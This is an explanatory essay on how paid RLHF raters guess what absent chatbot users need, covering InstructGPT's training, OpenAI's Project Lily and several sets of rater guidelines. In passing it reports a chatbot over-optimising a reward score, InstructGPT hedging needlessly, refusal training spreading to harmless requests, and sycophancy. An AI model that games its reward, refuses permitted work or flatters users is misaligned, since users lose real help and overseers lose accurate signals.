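# How paid raters interpret what AI users need

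## What raters do and where their judgements go

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Predicting text differs from helping someone, so developers train the model further, partly on the opinions of people they pay. These people, called raters, read a request and two or more answers to it, then mark which answer is best. Companies and researchers also call them labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or AI trainers. They work from written instructions, called rater guidelines, that define what counts as a good answer. The request often comes from a stranger they never hear from.

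Part of a rater's work is checking facts and grammar. But to judge which of two answers is better, a rater usually needs some idea of what the user wanted and what would be good for them.

### From a ranking to a retrained chatbot

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is still one of the fullest public accounts of its use on a general-purpose language model. It describes how researchers at OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They started with GPT-3, which continued text well but followed instructions badly. When they asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead.

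Their procedure went like this:

1. They gathered requests. Most came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page called the Playground. Raters wrote the rest, some of them to match uses that people had named when they applied for access.
2. Raters, from a team of about 40 contractors, wrote good answers to some 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.
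3. For some 33,000 requests, raters received between four and nine machine-written answers each and put them in order. An ordering of four answers contains six pairs, and an ordering of nine contains 36. Each pair is a preference comparison, a judgement that one answer to a request is better than another.
4. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, on those comparisons. It takes in a request and an answer and gives back a single number. Training adjusts it, by way of a formula called a loss function, until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers.
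5. The chatbot answered requests from a further set of some 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and training pushed the chatbot towards answers that score highly. A penalty kept it close to the version from the second step, because a chatbot that chases the score too hard can find answers that score well without being good.

In the fifth step, the reward model takes the raters' place and scores answers that none of them ever saw. A rater's ranking therefore very slightly changes how the chatbot answers everyone who uses it later, but it does nothing for the customer who typed the original request.

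One failure of InstructGPT illustrates how raters' judgements can shape a model's behaviour. The researchers asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would very likely explode, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the cannonball's size and its distance from the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were behind this. They had told raters to reward humility about what one knows, so raters may have favoured answers that hedge, and the reward model would then have learned to score hedging highly. They did not test this explanation. If they were right, the model could have picked up this irritating habit even though raters correctly followed a sensible-looking instruction.

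The method worked very well by the researchers' main measure. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the full-sized GPT-3. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is evidence against the model having merely learned the quirks of one small team. But all of these tests used raters to judge answers to requests that customers had written, so the results do not show whether the customers would have picked the same answers.

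### What has changed since 2022

The outline above still holds, but there are now more ways to get a preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook by Lambert, describes several. Software can check which answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or which answer follows an instruction such as starting every sentence of a poem with the letter g. Chatbot applications ask users to give a thumbs up or down, or to choose between two answers. Language models also do some of the comparing in place of people, as AI raters.

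Collecting human judgements has become an industry. A developer that wants comparisons usually buys them from a data vendor, after the two agree on long instructions covering priorities and corner cases. Lambert gives the example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which the vendor delivers weekly batches for six weeks. Comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models, so a developer usually has to buy more as its model changes. Meta, for example, collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

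Instead of ranking up to nine answers, a rater now typically sees two and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers often discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer won. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

AI developers still use human raters, even though many substitutes are available. In the system card published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic states that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports, citing the company's own risk report, that roughly 50,000 people produced around 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April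 2026. That total is not a count of ratings, since it includes exchanges by people whose job was to provoke the model into misbehaving.

OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's replies to real users (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). Some of its projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Mercor, one of the firms that hire these contractors, forbids them to use language models for the work and removes those it catches. This rule makes little sense unless the buyer wants something from a person that it cannot get by running another model. The evidence for Google is weaker. Its Gemini chatbot carries a notice that humans review some saved chats (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*),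 but people can review a chat without comparing answers.

Developers have not disclosed how much of a current chatbot's behaviour comes from raters, and outsiders cannot tell. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, but notes that professional workforces still generate the datasets for the most popular ones. Other influences also shape behaviour. Anthropic, for example, describes its later training as aiming at the values in its own document, Claude's constitution.

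### Asking, wanting and needing

Suppose somebody pastes a job advert and a cover letter into a chatbot and types "cut this to 200 words". The request is for a shorter letter, and the intent behind it is presumably to get an interview. If the advert calls for a driving licence and the letter never mentions one, the person may also need to have that gap pointed out. A need here is whatever would in fact serve the user, whether or not the user asked for it or would choose it.

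A rater might then be shown two answers. The first is a tidy letter of exactly 200 words, as requested. The second is 215 words long and adds a note about the missing licence. The second looks more likely to get the applicant an interview, unless the letter has to go into an online form that rejects anything over the limit. The applicant may also have no licence and have left the subject out on purpose. The rater can't ask the applicant about either possibility but still has to pick an answer.

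Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that act on the user's intention. They included both explicit intentions, such as the instruction itself, and implicit ones, such as getting an answer that is truthful and neither toxic nor otherwise harmful. Including the second kind stretches the meaning of "intention", because someone who asks for a cruel joke about a colleague does not implicitly want a kind one. Refusing may well be right, but the reason is what would be good for the user or the colleague, and someone other than the user has decided that. Describing the refusal as the user's intent makes that decision harder to notice.

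They acknowledged that the raters had not written the requests, so a rater's interpretation of a request could differ from what the user meant.

### Delegated interpretation

Delegated interpretation means deciding what an absent person needs while following a third party's instructions. People did this long before AI. When oat milk runs out, a supermarket worker packing an online order follows the shop's rules about substitutes, but still has to guess whether the customer avoids dairy or just likes oats. The customer can hand back the wrong carton at the door. A chatbot user can't reject a rater's choice this way, because the choice is used in training and affects answers to other people.

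Chatbot rating involves four parties. The user writes the request. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, owns the model, sets the guidelines and decides how to use the ratings. A contracting firm, such as Mercor or Scale AI, usually recruits the raters for the developer. The rater makes the choice. Raters get their pay and instructions from the developer, commonly through the firm, and get little from the user beyond the text of a conversation.

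Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their model learned the preferences of a particular set of raters, and that those preferences were influenced by the instructions, by the fact that this was a paid job, and by who gave the instructions. The researchers' own preferences also had an influence, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also noted that OpenAI's customers included businesses building products for other people. A business may want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Raters could not see which setting a request came from.

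Sometimes the rater also writes the request. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, the worker chats with the model and chooses between two replies at each turn. The worker still stands in for users in general, but not for a particular absent person. Lambert also raises a reason to keep the two roles separate, which is that people who judge replies to their own messages may reward flattery. A stranger has less to gain from a compliment meant for somebody else, so the user's absence can also be an advantage.

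Writing about welfare programmes, the philosopher Nancy Fraser asked who gets to say what people need. In *Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation*, Fraser (1987) complained that Americans argued over how far the state should satisfy people's needs while taking the needs themselves as obvious. In her view, the interpretation of needs is "itself a political stake". Fraser uses the example of homelessness in *Fortunes of Feminism*. Hardly anyone disputes that homeless people need shelter in order to live, but people disagree about what they need in order to have shelter. It could be a spot by a hot-air vent where nobody disturbs them, a bed in a temporary hostel or a permanent home. If they need a home, they may also need a rent subsidy, a job or day care. Claims about needs have the form "A needs X in order to Y", and each X raises the further question of what A needs in order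 to get it. People who agree on the first need disagree about the later ones, so it matters who specifies them and with what interests. The job applicant needs a better letter in order to get an interview, but somebody has to decide whether "better" means shorter or franker. In RLHF, a rater working under a developer's guidelines makes that decision.

In *The Struggle over Needs*, Fraser (1989) argued that some interpretations are better than others and proposed two tests: how democratic, equal and fair the process behind an interpretation was, and whether accepting it would leave some groups worse off than others. *On Nancy Fraser's "Women, Welfare and the Politics of Need Interpretation"*, a reply to the earlier essay, objects that Fraser leaves needs without a foundation. The objection has some force here, since a perfectly fair process could still send the applicant off with the wrong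 letter. The comparison with welfare is also imperfect, because a chatbot user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question or try a competitor, which a person claiming benefits mostly cannot do. But the claimant at least knows that an office has made a decision about them.

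## Judging a request when the user is absent

The raters who helped train InstructGPT worked on a web page that showed a customer's request next to one answer. They scored the answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it gave harmful advice. After scoring every answer to a request, they ranked the answers, with ties allowed. The screenshots that Ouyang and colleagues published show no information about the customer.

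The researchers asked raters to infer, as best they could, what the writer of each request intended. Some customers typed an instruction, such as "Write a story about a wise frog". Others gave no instruction, and the rater had to work out that someone who pasted in two frog stories wanted another, or that someone who wrote only the opening of a story wanted the rest. Raters skipped a request if the task was very unclear, and generally also if they lacked the expertise to judge it.

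Skipping makes sense, because a wild guess adds nothing useful to the reward model's training data. But skipping only helps when the rater notices the confusion. Someone who asks "What is a transformer?" may mean the electrical device or the kind of neural network behind chatbots. A rater who thinks of only one of these will find the question clear and won't skip it.

For a while the researchers also had raters mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They stopped because raters had to speculate too much about how the answer would be used. A stream of insults would do harm in a public chatbot, but someone building an insult filter might need one. The researchers relied instead on narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Raters can answer the second question only because it specifies a setting,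 which may not be the one the user had in mind.

Ouyang and colleagues knew that raters could misread a request, but they did not report asking any customers what they had meant, so the size of the problem is unknown.

### Project Lily

OpenAI's more recent raters sometimes get more to go on. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels and real users' requests from Project Lily, the company's internal name for the work of rating ChatGPT's replies to real users. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and then goes through three stages:

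1. The contractor reads a real user's request, which can include a whole conversation with ChatGPT.
2. The contractor summarises what they believe the user is asking ChatGPT to do.
3. The contractor rates and criticises a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

Writing a summary is better than leaving the interpretation in the rater's head. If two raters prefer different answers, their summaries could help show whether they understood the request differently or just disagreed about the answers. Cox does not report whether OpenAI uses them this way. There is also no sign that OpenAI shows the summary to the user, the only person who can correct it.

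The contractor sometimes sees a "user memories summary" above the request. It outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live and other personal context. This could help a lot with a question about tax, for example, where the right answer depends on the country. It could also mislead the contractor, because a user whose history is full of legal work may be asking today's question on behalf of a teenage daughter.

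According to the documents, contractors in Project Lily train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. This part of their work is not an attempt to guess what the user would like, and a user who enjoys flattery might well choose the answer that the contractor marks down.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it first passes conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when it has little context. The guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. The details that identify people often also explain what they need. If somebody asks how to tell a manager about a rare illness, removing the name of the illness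 protects them but leaves the rater with less idea of what a good answer would be.

Many users probably don't know that contractors may read their chats. Some of the requests Cox saw ask ChatGPT to keep the conversation to itself, and a person who works with the requests told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their chats. That is one worker's impression, and nobody seems to have surveyed users. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells people that humans may read their conversations, but it pointed to a help page after publication, according to Constantin. Constantin also cites a September 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient could not identify them. Anthropic told reporters that it uses human review only for users who have switched on a setting, and that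 it removes account identifiers first.

Apart from the privacy problem, a user who doesn't know a rater will read the request can't add explanations for the rater, such as "I'm a nurse, so the dosage question is routine."

### One request with several readings

Suppose a user types, "My boss keeps giving me weekend work. What do I say?" A rater sees two answers. One is a polite four-sentence message to the boss, ready to send. The other sympathises, asks whether the weekends are paid, and suggests that the user decide what outcome they want before raising the subject.

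Some raters will take "What do I say?" literally and choose the message, because the user asked for words. Others will notice "keeps", imagine that the user is worn out, and choose the answer that offers support. Both groups have tried carefully to infer the user's intent. The user may also want to know whether they can legally refuse, or may be glad of the overtime and want to accept without seeming desperate.

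The request leaves out facts a rater would need to choose between these readings, such as what the contract says, whether the user fears losing the job, or whether they have already complained. A memories summary might help. If it showed that the user had spent the past month writing job applications, a rater might favour a blunter message, assuming the user is leaving anyway. But the user might have written those applications for somebody else.

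In Project Lily, one contractor might summarise this request as "wants a message to send to their boss" and another as "wants advice about being overworked". A developer would discover the difference only by giving both contractors the same request. InstructGPT's researchers mostly had one rater judge each comparison to save money, so they usually would not have recorded a second interpretation.

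A rater who can't tell what the user wanted may prefer an answer that covers everything, with a message, some sympathy and a paragraph on employment law. This is a reasonable hedge against misreading the user. It might also be one reason chatbots give long answers to people who wanted two lines, though none of the research discussed here tests that.

### How much requests leave out

The weekend request is not unusually vague. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), Malaviya, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 3,580 requests from five collections used to test chatbots into overlapping categories. About 76% were open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would do. About 19% depended on opinion or personal values, and 18% lacked information essential to a meaningful answer. Three language models, judging separately, all classified 1,881 of the requests, slightly over half, as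 needing more context.

The researchers then had language models invent the missing context as follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up might establish that the user has high blood pressure. Human raters compared pairs of answers, either with or without seeing this context. They agreed with each other about 3 to 9 percentage points more often when they saw it, but only one of the six increases was statistically significant. With the context, both human and AI raters also gave fewer reasons about style, tone or length and more about relevance and completeness.

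Malaviya and colleagues stress that context can reverse which model wins, but giving it only to the human raters did not change the winner in either of the two pairings described here. Without context, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%. When only the raters received the context, the result for the same answers barely changed, at 51% to 41%. GPT-4o took the lead, by 53% to 33%, when the models also received the context before answering. The reversal in this pairing therefore seems to have come from answers that suited the user better, not from raters changing their minds about the same answers. Context for the raters alone had a larger effect in the other pairing, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1 shrank from 21 points to 9 and ties rose from 4% to 18%.

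Context may matter more where a bad answer can hurt somebody. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), judges scored the safety of chatbots' health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, with and without information about the user. Health advice that scored about 5 without that information scored about 4 for users of medium vulnerability. For users of low vulnerability, advice scored between 5 and 6. The researchers think judges who know nothing about the user assume an average one. In the weekend example, a flat refusal that would suit a senior engineer could be disastrous for somebody whose visa depends on the job.

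### What the user types next

A user's reply to an answer is often the best evidence of what they wanted. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems* (2024), Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke tested how much seeing that reply affects raters. They had 84 crowdworkers rate a system's suggestions from 0 to 100, using 100 exchanges from conversations about film recommendations. Some workers saw only the request and the suggestion, while others also saw the user's next message. In one exchange, the user asks for something light but thought-provoking, like *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, and the system suggests *The Matrix*. The user replies that this isn't what they had in mind and asks for films by Christopher Nolan.

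When workers could see the user's next message, their median rating for usefulness fell from 70 to 56. Without it, they rated usefulness much as they rated relevance, which is how well the suggestion appeared to fit the request. A film suggestion can fit perfectly and still be useless because the user has already seen it. Seeing the next message also raised some ratings, since some users were pleased by a suggestion that didn't match what they had asked for, and fewer suggestions were rated in the bottom fifth of the scale.

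Siro and colleagues also report that the next message helped workers agree about ambiguous requests, but their evidence for this is weak. Overall agreement on usefulness fell slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Their evidence is that 22 exchanges moved from the more disputed half to the less disputed half once workers saw the next message. But about 50 exchanges started in the more disputed half, so around 25 would have moved even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated.

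Developers can also raise agreement by telling raters what the user needs. In *Context Does Matter* (2024), crowdworkers agreed more about relevance and usefulness when they saw an automatically generated statement of the user's need instead of the whole dialogue. Project Lily has a similar summarising stage, but its contractors write their own summaries. A shared summary tends to make raters agree even if it is wrong. If every rater read that the weekend user "wants a message to send to their boss", nearly all would choose the message, including those who would otherwise have suspected that the user needed something else.

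A rater who sees only the original request cannot guess some of what the user reveals later. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots. A language model judged that 48% of them would apply to anybody asking the same question. Much of the rest concerned the particular user. For example, somebody asks for a pasta recipe and only then mentions that it should be vegan. A person who checked a sample agreed with most of the model's judgments.

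For the complaints that applied to everyone, the researchers had models revise the original answer with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. An AI rater then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the rater preferred it just 34% of the time. That figure is shaky because another model decided what counted as fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human checker on real conversations. In a more controlled version of the experiment, where the researchers planted the errors, the AI rater picked the right revision 55% of the time. This was still poor for a choice between a correct answer and an incorrect one, although the rater could also call a tie. Human raters might do better, but they also wouldn't know what had bothered the user.

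### Raters who play the user

Raters can avoid this problem by writing the requests themselves. InstructGPT's raters did this at the start of the project, because few people were yet sending instructions to GPT-3. They made up some of the tasks entirely by themselves. A rater who writes a request and then judges the answers, as in the early Anthropic interface, knows what they meant by it.

But what they meant may differ from what a real user means. A rater who makes up the weekend-work request doesn't have to face the boss, and may choose a bold answer that a nervous employee would never send. People paid to invent requests are also unlikely to think of the half-finished, embarrassing or oddly specific ones that users type when they believe nobody is reading.

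Developers can give raters artificial requests whose intent the raters know, or real requests whose intent they have to guess. Whether guessing is a serious problem depends on how good people are at it.

### Comparing outsiders with users

Several research groups have compared ratings from people who took part in a conversation with ratings from outsiders who read it afterwards. *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) used 1,920 conversations with four chatbots from before ChatGPT. Participants role-played an assigned emotion and situation, then rated the chatbot. Three crowdworkers per task later read the conversations and answered the same questions.

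The outsiders' ratings of individual conversations had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The outsiders also barely agreed with each other, scoring between 0.05 and 0.11 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance-level agreement. When each group's ratings were averaged for each chatbot, the correlation between the groups rose to 0.97, but their rankings of the chatbots matched less closely, and that match could have been due to chance.

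GPT-4, given the same conversations and detailed instructions, reached 0.58. This suggests that the text contained clues to the participants' opinions that the human outsiders missed or weighed inconsistently, so the user's absence doesn't fully explain their poor performance. AI raters did worse in *Evaluating Speech-to-Text x LLM x Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (2025), where most AI-generated quality scores had a correlation below 0.11 with users' own satisfaction.

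The participants in Svikhnushina and Pu's data were acting, so they are an imperfect stand-in for real users. The conversations in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) were closer to real use. The researchers had 39 crowdworkers talk to GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and half of the 314 conversations were about an emotional experience of the worker's own. Three outsiders then rated each of 96 conversations "as if they were the users", which is roughly what an RLHF rater has to do.

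In one conversation, a user excited about moving out west gave the chatbot 1 out of 5, while outside raters gave it an average of 3.67. Yet across all the emotional conversations, the two groups' averages were nearly identical, at 3.47 and 3.50, so comparing averages alone would have hidden the disagreement. Numaya and colleagues found that users strongly preferred chatbots whose style felt similar to their own. Outsiders' judgements of that similarity were not clearly related to the users' own, and the outsiders agreed poorly with each other.

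An older comparison, in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), had a similar result. An expert rated conversations from the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational systems, which the users had already rated themselves. Agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.13 on Cohen's kappa. The expert gave low ratings to 56% of the conversations, and the users to 40%. The expert wasn't necessarily wrong, since a user can enjoy a conversation without noticing its mistakes. *Rethinking Response Evaluation from Interlocutor's Eye for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2024) points out that a participant and an outsider may prefer different replies that are both valid.

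Researchers have also asked outsiders directly what somebody else would prefer. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or "About the same", for each of 175 pairs of dialogues. They agreed 47% of the time, or 65% excluding ties. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) compared such guesses with people's own answers and found that human judges often guessed wrong.

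The support reading of the weekend-work request depends on noticing how somebody feels, and strangers seem to be bad at this. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 social media users labelled the emotions expressed in 729 of their own posts. Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list of 27 emotions plus "neutral". Agreement between the strangers' majority label and the user's own label ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the emotion. Averaged across the emotions, the strangers identified less than a third of what the users had reported. Strangers of the same age group, gender and race as the user did slightly better, but still badly. The users were labelling emotions they thought they had expressed, so the strangers did not have to detect anything deliberately hidden.

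These findings are fairly discouraging, but they mostly concern casual or emotional conversation, where tastes differ most. Outsiders are presumably much better at judging whether code does what the user asked. Trained RLHF raters may also be more careful than crowdworkers earning a few cents or dollars a task. None of these experiments had a chatbot's real user and one of its trained raters judge the same pair of answers, which would be the most direct test.

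### Whether the misreadings cancel out

People who test search engines ran into this problem long before chatbots. They pay assessors to decide which documents are relevant to a search, then score search engines on how well they find those documents. Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) asked in *Relevance assessment* whether it matters who the assessors are. Their "gold" judges were experts who had thought up the search topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were non-experts who had not thought up the topics either.

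The three groups showed low agreement about which documents were relevant. But replacing gold judges with silver or bronze ones changed the search engines' scores and rankings only slightly, though consistently. Soboroff and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may be an acceptable substitute if systems are compared cautiously, but that gold judges are better. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated the exercise on a newer collection with two additional assessors per topic, and again found low agreement but stable rankings.

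The best reason for thinking that RLHF can tolerate a lot of misreading is that raters' errors may roughly cancel over thousands of comparisons, if some raters think the user wants a script when they want support and others make the opposite mistake. The errors won't cancel if most raters lean the same way. The outsiders in Li and colleagues' experiment mainly missed emotions. Raters who did the same would repeatedly favour the script, and the reward model would learn to favour it too. Training a chatbot is also more demanding than ranking search engines, because a reward model has to score individual answers to individual people, while a ranking only has to get the order of a few systems right on average.

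Users' own judgements are also an imperfect standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, then repeated the same comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer again in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had originally called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

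People's inconsistency puts a rough limit on how well anybody could predict their choices. Suppose a person choosing between two options picks their usual favourite 80% of the time. If they choose twice, their picks will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and an outsider who always knew the favourite would match 80% of their choices. A rater who matches a user 65% of the time is therefore doing better than it sounds, although ten people are too few to put much weight on the exact numbers.

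Users also express different opinions depending on how they are asked. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people about a chatbot they had just used. Their numerical ratings were only weakly related to the opinions they expressed in the interview, and were much more generous. Neither measure would have shown whether the answer ended up helping, for example whether the boss stopped sending work at weekends.

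## What the guidelines decide in advance

Before raters read the request about weekend work, the developer has given them instructions that define a good answer. The developer has usually also decided which qualities matter most when no answer has all of them. These decisions settle part of what the user needs.

### How OpenAI defined "helpful"

Ouyang and colleagues published a long excerpt from the instructions they used in InstructGPT's final evaluation. Raters had to check whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer was one that followed the user's intention and helped them with their task. The instructions gave examples of what this involves:

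- answering the question the user meant to ask, "even if they mis-asked it"
- writing clearly, without rambling or repeating the question
- remembering that users live in different countries, so "football" may not mean American football
- asking for clarification if the request is too confusing
- not assuming extra context, unless the task calls for it

To explain the last item, the researchers described a user who pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply. The reply shouldn't say the user is busy this time but free next weekend, because the user never said so. But if someone asks for an email to Socrates, the model can make up any details.

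The first item lets raters look past a user's words, which not everyone would allow. It can also conflict with the last item. A ready-made message to the boss about weekend work has to take some position, such as refusing the work or asking for extra pay. If it refuses, the instructions would allow one rater to decide that the user obviously meant to refuse, and another to mark the message down for inventing a decision the user hasn't made.

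For most tasks, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task didn't involve a "high stakes" matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

Suppose a user wants Friday off for a concert and asks for an email telling their manager that they have a stomach bug. One answer is a convincing email. The other declines to write the lie and offers a polite request for a day off. The false email is more helpful by OpenAI's definition. It may not count as untruthful, because the instructions are mostly about giving accurate information and not misleading the user, and this email misleads only the manager. But it could harm the user, who may get into trouble if the manager finds out. Two careful raters could apply this rule and choose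 different answers, because each has to decide whether the false email is "much" more helpful, whether the risk is slight, and whether somebody's job is a high-stakes matter.

### Putting the rater in the user's place

In borderline cases, raters were also instructed to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive" from a customer assistant who was trying to help with the task.

After trying to work out what the user intended, raters now report what they themselves would like. A rater who is an experienced programmer might prefer three lines of code with no explanation, but a user who is a beginner may not know where to put them.

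The rule is defensible. People usually know their own tastes better than a stranger's, and the outsiders in the earlier experiments were often bad at guessing what users thought, so a rater's real preference may be more informative than their guess about an imaginary person. For many tasks the rule also makes no difference, because the rater and the user would both want the summary that gets the facts right. But the rule applies to borderline cases, and people's tastes and circumstances probably differ in many of them. The reward model can't distinguish comparisons based on a reading of the user from those based on the rater's own taste.

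The instructions treated uncertainty about harm differently from uncertainty about what a user would like. If two answers were about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways, raters had to consider which was more likely to harm the people most affected by the task, and mark a tie if they couldn't tell. If they didn't know which answer the user would like, they had to fall back on their own preference.

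### Different priorities for training and testing

The raters had followed a different order of priorities when they produced InstructGPT's training data, putting helpfulness to the user first. Ouyang and colleagues explained that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that teaching a model to refuse requests raised difficult design questions. Some applications are riskier than others, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing harmless requests too.

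Under the training rules, a rater would probably rate the false email to the manager well above the request for leave. In the final evaluation, the same rater could correctly prefer the request for leave, even though the user had typed the same words and wanted the same day off.

InstructGPT was trained on labels that put helpfulness first, which may have influenced how it behaved. "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" says the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually did what users asked, even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This is consistent with the labeling priorities, but a model that had simply become better at following instructions might do the same. The researchers did not test this by training a second model on labels with the opposite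 priorities.

InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 is also a little more impressive because raters in the evaluation applied priorities that its training data had not followed.

### Other guidelines

Other organisations have given raters more freedom than OpenAI did, or divided the job differently. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Stanford's *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) asked raters for their own preferences. Peking University's *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu et al., 2023) had raters rank answers once for helpfulness and again for harmlessness. The contracting firm Mercor publishes *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample for companies that want to write their own instructions.

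The table shows how each set of guidelines would apply to the concert request. The last column is an interpretation, since none of the guidelines mention such a case.

| Guidelines | What "helpful" means | What wins in a conflict | Likely choice for the concert request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training | Being useful to the user | Helpfulness | The false email |
| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluation | Following the user's intention and helping with the task | Usually truthfulness and harmlessness | Either, depending on how the rater applies the exception |
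| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness task | Helping as a friend or an expert would | The rater's overall judgement, with polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests | Either, depending on how bad the rater thinks the lie is |
| Dubois and colleagues | Mostly up to the rater | The rater's judgement and preference | Whichever the rater likes better |
| Mercor | Following instructions and helping to solve the task | Helpfulness, then accuracy, then harmlessness | The false email |
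| Ji and colleagues | Giving questioners what they want, regardless of safety or correctness | Neither, because there are two rankings | The false email for helpfulness and the leave request for harmlessness |

Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked collection. Their approach was not entirely hands-off, though. The longer version of their instructions would have given a worker who read it a fairly clear idea of what Anthropic meant by "helpful". In one example, a user who already owns a cat has just got a dog and wants the two to get along. Bai and colleagues criticised an answer that began by asking for more detail about the pets, because the assistant didn't need it, as well as answers that cited an invented website or described a son called Cody who was good with animals. The answer they called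 great suggested introducing the pets slowly, giving each a safe place to retreat to, and getting professional help if serious problems arose.

The same instructions distinguished emotional requests from practical ones. Someone in a difficult personal situation might need empathy, while someone seeking practical help would want a concise reply without irrelevant questions. This advice is sensible, but the weekend-work request could be either kind. Anthropic's workers usually knew which kind of help they wanted, though, because they had written the requests themselves.

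Raters didn't always follow their instructions. Anthropic warned them that the model had no internet access and often made up web addresses, but they still often preferred answers with links that didn't work. Bai and colleagues had not expected the raters to do much fact-checking. Instructions can only affect ratings if raters remember them and have time to apply them.

In *AlpacaFarm*, raters considered whether an answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which answer they found more pleasing. The guidelines didn't rank these criteria, and ended with an instruction to use their judgement and their "own preference". The raters chose the longer answer 62% of the time and favoured answers containing lists 69% of the time. The guidelines didn't cover length or lists, whereas OpenAI had told its raters that a helpful answer isn't overly long. Some of the longer answers may have been better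 for other reasons, but without guidance on length, the raters' own taste in length goes into the data. The Stanford researchers had also selected raters who tended to agree with them, so the preferences they collected weren't those of raters in general.

Mercor's sample instructions are a template, so they don't show what any client used. They say that the project aims to discover which responses people prefer, but they tell raters to rank responses by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order". A rater who prefers an accurate answer to a more helpful one must still rank the more helpful one higher, so the ranking doesn't record the rater's preference.

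### Separating help from harm

*BeaverTails* tells raters that law and morality are unimportant when they rank answers for helpfulness, and that what matters is "to get the job done!" If a user asks for a plan to commit a crime, a more detailed and practical plan counts as more helpful. Raters assess safety separately. They first check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and "non-violent unethical behavior", and then rank the answers from safest to least safe.

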